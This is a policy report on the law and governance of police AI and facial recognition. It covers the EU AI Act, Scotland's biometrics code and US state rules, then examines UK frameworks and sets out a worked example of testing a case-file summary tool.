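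The other ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused.

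Police also cannot use the exceptions until their country passes its own law allowing it. Under these rules, the force probably could not use the van on Saturday. Sixty of the people on the list might qualify as suspects, and the ten missing people might also qualify under the exceptions, but the force has no evidence that scanning this street on this day is strictly necessary to find any of them.

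It is less certain how the law will be enforced than what it says. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Attending one was a minor offence, far below the four-year threshold, and lawyers disputed whether the system worked quickly enough to count as live.

The Act classes searches of stored images as high-risk but does not ban them. Police must get approval within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The doorbell search at the start of this report fits that exception, so the most common British use of facial recognition would not need a judge's approval in the EU either. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

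Another ban covers building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. It matters for cases like that of Angela Lipps, whom American police identified from a social media photograph.

### Scotland

Scotland has a general code for biometric data, which England and Wales still lack. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created an independent commissioner, and the code of practice took effect in November 2022. It covers Police Scotland, the Scottish Police Authority and the body that investigates complaints against the police. It sets 12 principles, including necessity, proportionality and respect for human rights, and applies to photographs as well as DNA and fingerprints. People can complain to the commissioner if they think police have broken the code in handling their data. The commissioner can issue a notice ordering compliance, and can report a body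 that ignores it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court.

This resembles what ministers now propose for England and Wales, but it came before live cameras rather than after. Police Scotland doesn't use live facial recognition, though it searches stored images. According to Computer Weekly, the Scottish government confirmed in June 2026 that it would make sure police use is lawful before any deployments.

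The biometrics code has not brought all the rules up to date. *Scotland's biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reports that Scotland's 2011 CCTV framework has not kept up with AI-enabled video analysis and live facial recognition. Software that tracks a man by his red coat may use no biometric data, so a biometrics code may not cover it. JUSTICE's approach, which starts from a tool's purpose, would cover it.

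### The United States

Congress has passed no law specifically on police facial recognition, so the rules depend on the state and often the city. Washington State has required a warrant or court order for real-time identification since 2021, except in emergencies. Montana also requires a warrant for most searches of stored images, and it bans continuous facial surveillance. Maryland keeps match results out of trials, allows searches only for listed crimes, and bars live identification. Police in Maryland could not send out the van in the example deployment, and police in Washington would usually need a judge's approval first.

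Some US cities went further by banning these tools. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, extended a ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Santa Cruz, an early customer of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. New Orleans banned facial recognition that same year but relaxed the ban in 2022, and Virginia went from near-prohibition for local police to regulated use in about a year. Both changes came as violent crime was rising. Police can also get around a city ban, as San Francisco officers did by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A statewide law is much harder to get around, which is the best argument for a single national law in Britain too.

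Some US states regulate number-plate readers more specifically than Britain does. New Hampshire police must delete a reading within three minutes unless it matches a wanted vehicle, whereas Britain's national system keeps readings for up to a year. The limit that the US Constitution places on plate readers is unsettled. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records, and campaigners argue that a dense enough network of plate readers reveals as much about people's movements. In January 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument in a case about Norfolk, Virginia, which had more than 170 cameras, but left open the possibility that a larger network could be unconstitutional.

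New York and New Jersey have not yet settled how police may use these tools. New York State bans facial recognition in schools but has no equivalent law for police, and legislators have repeatedly introduced bills to stop police using biometric surveillance without passing them. A narrower proposal would set a 48-hour limit on keeping number-plate data. New York City's police department must publish a policy for each surveillance tool it uses, but this requirement does not limit how it uses the tool. New Jersey's limits have come mainly from officials and judges. In 2020, the attorney general told prosecutors to stop using Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures taken from the internet, and a 2023 court ruling gave defendants access to details of the facial recognition searches that identified them. These limits depend on who holds office and which cases reach court, and the ruling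 does not help people whom police scan but never charge.

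## What do police governance frameworks require, and do they work?

Much of the process of adopting a new police tool depends on guidance that police bodies wrote for themselves. The guidance contains good questions, but very little of it can compel a chief officer to answer them.

### What each framework asks a force to do

The shortest framework is the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*, which every member of the council endorsed in September 2023. Its principles commit forces to AI that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, but it sets no tests that a tool has to pass. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, chief constables and Police and Crime Commissioners must uphold the principles with support from their ethics committees.

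Two documents from 2025 turn the principles into tasks for project teams. The police chiefs' AI Playbook advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to measure racial differences when they evaluate it. The Responsible AI Checklist, which PROBabLE Futures wrote with the police chiefs, has teams work through questions about matters such as bias, transparency and accountability.

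The College of Policing's professional practice on data-driven technologies, published in June 2025, is the most detailed framework. It has three stages: Engage, Evolve and Embed. A force defines the problem and looks for less intrusive solutions, adapts the chosen tool to police work, then tests, authorises and monitors it. The College's *Introduction* (2025) tells forces to match this effort to the tool's likely effect on people, and excludes covert uses.

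INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, publish a toolkit with questionnaires that a force can use to judge whether it is ready for AI and what harm a system might do. The AP4AI project, which Sheffield Hallam University runs with the EU police agency Europol, consulted the public in 30 countries to develop 12 accountability principles for AI. One of them, compellability, means that overseers should be able to demand information from the police instead of relying on what the police volunteer. The university's security research centre, CENTRIC, has since written a British version, *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), which assigns duties to particular roles from a system's design or purchase through to its retirement.

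None of these documents is law. The College of Policing expects officers to take its professional practice guidance into account, but a force can depart from it for a clear reason. The College's separate guide, *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), "does not introduce new obligations". The Covenant is a promise by chief officers, and British forces can ignore the INTERPOL and Europol frameworks.

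Some steps in the guidance repeat legal duties, such as assessing data protection risks and checking for discrimination, so a force that skips them may break the law. English courts also expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to, so people can go to court to enforce national principles that a force has written into its local rules. Surrey and Sussex wrote the principles into a joint policy, Surrey Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers staff use of ChatGPT as well as the systems that the two forces buy or build.

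### PoliceAI's tests and the missing register

PoliceAI gives chief officers evidence about a tool before they buy it. Besides evaluating products, its laboratory will adjust models to British policing, write prompt guides and run a "sandbox", a closed environment where forces can try a model on data before using it in real cases. Another team will help forces adopt the tools the laboratory has developed or tested, and will pay some of the set-up and training costs. The Police Digital Service, a separate body, checks whether the tools are secure.

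The public register is meant to show what each tool does, why the force uses it, what risks the force has identified and how it has reduced them. In June the National Police Chiefs' Council promised a first version in the autumn (*New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*). It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so nobody outside the police can yet judge how complete or candid it is.

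Its value will depend on whether entries include test results. In late 2024, an accurate entry for the national face search could have recorded that a laboratory had tested the software and that trained staff checked every match, yet omitted that the software was far more likely to return a false match for a Black woman than for a white man. A useful entry would give the error rates, the threshold, the test date and the kind of material the testers used.

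### One tool, taken through the checks

Suppose a force wants a language model to summarise domestic abuse case files so that supervisors can review cases faster. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *2024-2025 Police STAR Fund Project Outcomes* describes a similar prototype in South Yorkshire, which used open-source language models to help officers prepare case files.

The force first has to define the problem in terms it can test, such as "cut a supervisor's review from 40 minutes to 20 without missing signs of danger" rather than "save time". The stated purpose also limits how the force can use the tool. If the summary labels the victim "high risk", the software is predicting violence, which is a different use and needs its own evidence.

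Under the College of Policing's *Engage* (2025), using a tool is not proportionate if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. A fixed front page listing earlier incidents, injuries, weapons, children and court orders might achieve most of the same result, as might simple software that puts existing records in date order. The force should test at least one of these alongside the language model.

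Domestic abuse files hold medical details, accounts of sexual violence, information about children and sometimes the address of someone in hiding. Before development starts, the data protection assessment must establish where the supplier will process this material, how long it will keep it and whether it may train other models on it. The College requires an assessment for every such proposal, although the law requires one only for high-risk proposals.

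The College of Policing's *Embed* (2025) recommends a laboratory test on past data, then a trial in real conditions. For the laboratory test, experienced investigators could list the critical facts, such as strangulation or a breached court order, in each of several hundred closed files, then count the tool's summaries that omit one. They would have to do the same for officers' summaries, because the College wants evidence that a tool beats the existing method or does something new.

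A single force may struggle to produce that evidence. Suppose officers' summaries omit a critical fact in 8% of files and the model's summaries do so in 5%. In a test of 300 files, that would be 24 failures against 15, a gap that could be due to chance. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 1,000 files, each summarised both ways. Bias is even harder to detect. If 15 of the 300 victims were Black women, the expected number of failures among them would be less than one, so the test could not show whether the tool served them worse. PoliceAI could pool files from many forces and include more from small groups, which is probably the best argument for a national laboratory.

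The force also has to choose its own threshold for stopping use of a tool. For live facial recognition, the College of Policing suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people in most deployments. However, the College's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) explains that the general guidance does not set performance measures for individual tools, so nobody has decided how many dangerous omissions a summary tool may make.

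A workable rule would be to check 100 live summaries a month against the full files and pause the tool if ten or more omit a critical fact. If the true omission rate stayed at 5%, the rule would pause the tool by chance about once every three years. If an update doubled the rate to 10%, the rule would pause it within two months about 80% of the time. Any summary that confused the victim with the suspect should pause it at once. At an hour per file, these checks would take 1,200 hours a year, more than half a full-time post. The force should subtract that from the time it expects to save.

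Supervisors would need training too. The College's online course covers general principles, so the force would have to add practice on files with known omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice in a fluent summary. Prosecutors should know that the summaries exist. The force should keep each summary, with the version of the model that wrote it, because an injury left out of a summary could matter to either side at trial.

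The review date might be six months after launch. The College also wants forces to review and verify a tool again after any upgrade, so the contract should require the supplier to notify the force before changing the model.

The project lead, the data protection officer and the senior officer responsible for information risk must decide whether the test results are good enough. A senior leader then completes an authorisation that covers the legal powers, why the tool is necessary and why less intrusive means would not work. The force names one senior person with the power to halt the tool, and publishes the decision before launch. The College of Policing also wants forces to tell the commissioner's office before they deploy any AI, however low the risk. The commissioner is only notified and an ethics committee only advises, so nobody outside the force has to approve the tool.

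### Where mixed groups drew the line

Police forces might make better choices about AI if they consulted people outside the police earlier. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports on a one-day workshop that tried this with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. In mixed groups, they discussed 13 uses of AI with racial bias in mind and filled in 76 worksheets. They could rate a use as low risk (deploy with minimal checks), medium risk (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or unacceptable. Not every group rated every use.

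| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people by risk of reoffending | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
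| Answering public queries | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The groups accepted most uses, but with conditions. They wanted police to use live facial recognition only against crimes that cause serious harm, and to be open about who is on the watchlist. That is narrower than current practice in London, where police also use it to look for people who have missed a court date. Participants objected to the whole idea of reoffending scores, and to how police map hotspots, especially the reliance on arrest data.

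The domestic abuse tool would be close to a use that some groups found unacceptable. Two groups rated summaries of reports as medium risk and one as low, but two of the five groups that rated victim prediction found it unacceptable. One worksheet included a warning that people see Black women as less vulnerable, which would bias the training data. If summaries left out signs of danger more often for Black women, they would cause the same harm without containing a prediction.

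These ratings are a poor guide to public opinion. The organisers recruited largely through people already involved in the police's race action plan, which left out anyone who refuses to work with the police, and every group considered the uses in the same order. The researchers say that citing the workshop as proof of community consent would misuse it. They did not test whether any force changed a decision because of the workshop, and the use that all four groups rejected continues in West Yorkshire.

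Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reported broadly similar results from a larger survey. More than 60% of the public supported police use of AI, and there were also calls for more oversight.

### Do the frameworks change decisions?

Nobody seems to have compared forces that follow the guidance closely with forces that don't, so the evidence comes from compliance records and individual cases. The compliance records are poor. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each significant algorithm they use, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Police forces can publish records voluntarily, but only two police records had appeared by 2025.

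Biometrics commissioner William Webster has said that his office found "no evidence" of forces following the national model for deciding whether to buy new technology, according to Statewatch. He also thinks forces acquire powerful tools without fully understanding them. His remit covers cameras and biometrics, so he may have seen less of how forces buy office software.

Forces can also take years to follow guidance, even on a paper form. In 2022 the College recommended replacing DASH, a checklist that officers use to assess the risk to domestic abuse victims, with DARA, which is better at predicting harm. By August 2025, 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH. Forces that haven't changed a checklist in three years may also be slow to adopt a demanding process for testing AI.

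A force can complete a required document without thinking the risks through. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, found gaps on surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff in the data protection assessment for the Metropolitan Police's trial of Palantir software. The Information Commissioner's audit of facial recognition in five forces led to about 21 recommendations per force. Facial recognition is the most closely watched police technology in the country, so tools that attract less attention are unlikely to be better governed.

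Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition in March 2026 after a University of Cambridge study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people. At a setting that avoided wrongly flagging Black passers-by, the system missed more of the wanted people who were not Black. The College of Policing intends forces to test their systems and act on the results in this way, although Essex Police began using the cameras before it commissioned the study.

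West Midlands has the best-known local ethics committee, which the force and its commissioner set up in 2019. It is independent and publishes its advice. In 2020 its members unanimously rejected further work on a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Wired reported at the time that a coding error had made the model look much more accurate than it was. The developers had already found the error, so the committee deserves only part of the credit, but the public knows about the error because the committee published its papers.

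The same force later told Birmingham's safety advisory group about a football match that Microsoft Copilot had invented. An ethics committee can review only what somebody brings to it, and police are unlikely to submit a quick search for approval. Other areas are still copying the committee model. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that independent experts will examine police AI in that county. The panel could help show whether committees make a difference by publishing how many proposals it reviewed, how many it changed, how many the force dropped, and how many the force pursued against its advice.

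### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that police assess themselves. A force judges how risky its own tool is, which determines how much of the College's process it follows, and then judges the results. In a consultation response, the campaign group Privacy International argued that forces were already bound by the laws listed in the College's guidance, and that their deployments suggested they weren't following them. The College can reply that chief officers are legally responsible for their tools and know the work best, and that its guidance recommends outside experts for high-risk projects. That is a reasonable argument for letting forces decide whether to use a tool, but not a strong one for letting them decide how much scrutiny it needs, because they can miss the risks in tasks that look harmless, such as searching for a football fixture.

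StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, objects that transparency reports and evaluations cannot repair police data that misrepresents who commits crime. That is true, but a good evaluation can show that the data is too distorted to use, and the College tells forces to redesign or drop a tool that fails a test. The risk is that a force publishes an unfavourable evaluation and keeps using the tool anyway.

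PoliceAI faces a conflict of interest because it both tests tools and encourages forces to adopt them. Ministers have promised that it will free six million police hours a year, and its interim director, Alex Murray, previously led the police chiefs' work on AI. Andy Marsh, the head of the College that hosts it, wants it to test tools rigorously and then spread them "like wildfire through policing". PoliceAI's defenders can point out that it isn't meant to make money from its products, that forces are more likely to share real case files with a police body than with a critic, and that a failed tool would embarrass it. The simplest safeguard would be for PoliceAI to publish its negative results, because nobody can tell how strict its tests are if it reports only on the products it recommends.

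The UK government expects the planned register to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which cover matters such as law enforcement, commercial interests and national security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a burglar could exploit a list of the places a system cannot see. But under freedom of information law, police normally have to weigh the public interest before withholding commercial or law enforcement material, so a supplier's wish for privacy is not enough. If the register adopts the exemptions without that test, police will be able to withhold more from it than they could under the law itself. Ministers also say they expect every chief constable to complete the register and "will act" if they don't, but haven't said how.

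Most of the guidance is also written for tools with one defined job. The College asks for clear limits on how, when and where a force uses each technology, which suits a face search better than a general-purpose assistant. A force can treat each use as a separate tool, as in the domestic abuse example. This works for planned projects but not for the hundreds of small tasks that staff will give a chatbot. The government seems to recognise the gap, because PoliceAI's first-year priorities include working out suitable safeguards for Copilot.

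### What would work better

The proposed remedies would address different failures. Relins and Birks want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence for each police task. A pause would stop the domestic abuse tool until somebody had run a large enough test, but it would not have affected the biased face search, which is narrow AI.

Ministers could make funding depend on proof that a tool works without passing a new law, because the Home Office already attaches terms to its police grants. PoliceAI's help with set-up costs is a mild version of this, since it is meant for tools that the laboratory has developed, tuned, tested or assured. A stricter version would release money for a national rollout only after a published trial met targets set in advance. Such a condition would not cover the core budgets from which forces have paid for most of their AI, or affect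 free chatbots that staff can open in a browser.

The PROBabLE Futures researchers want compulsory transparency and national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a regulator to enforce mandatory testing before use, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, a named person accountable for every AI-assisted decision, and a right for those affected to be told. But forces went back to the biased setting on the national face search despite independent tests, so testing also needs a deadline for publication and somebody outside the police who can order a change. The statutory body that ministers have proposed could do this for facial recognition, but its remit may not extend to software that summarises a case file.

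Requiring national tests only for tools that can affect an arrest, a charge or a victim's safety, and auditing the rest at random, would be cheaper than testing every product in every force, which would be slow and, for a tool that blacks out phone numbers, a waste. Each year an auditor could pick 20 entries from the register and ask each force for its test report, the threshold at which it would stop using the tool, and the name of the person who can switch it off. A force that could not produce these within a week would probably not have done the work.
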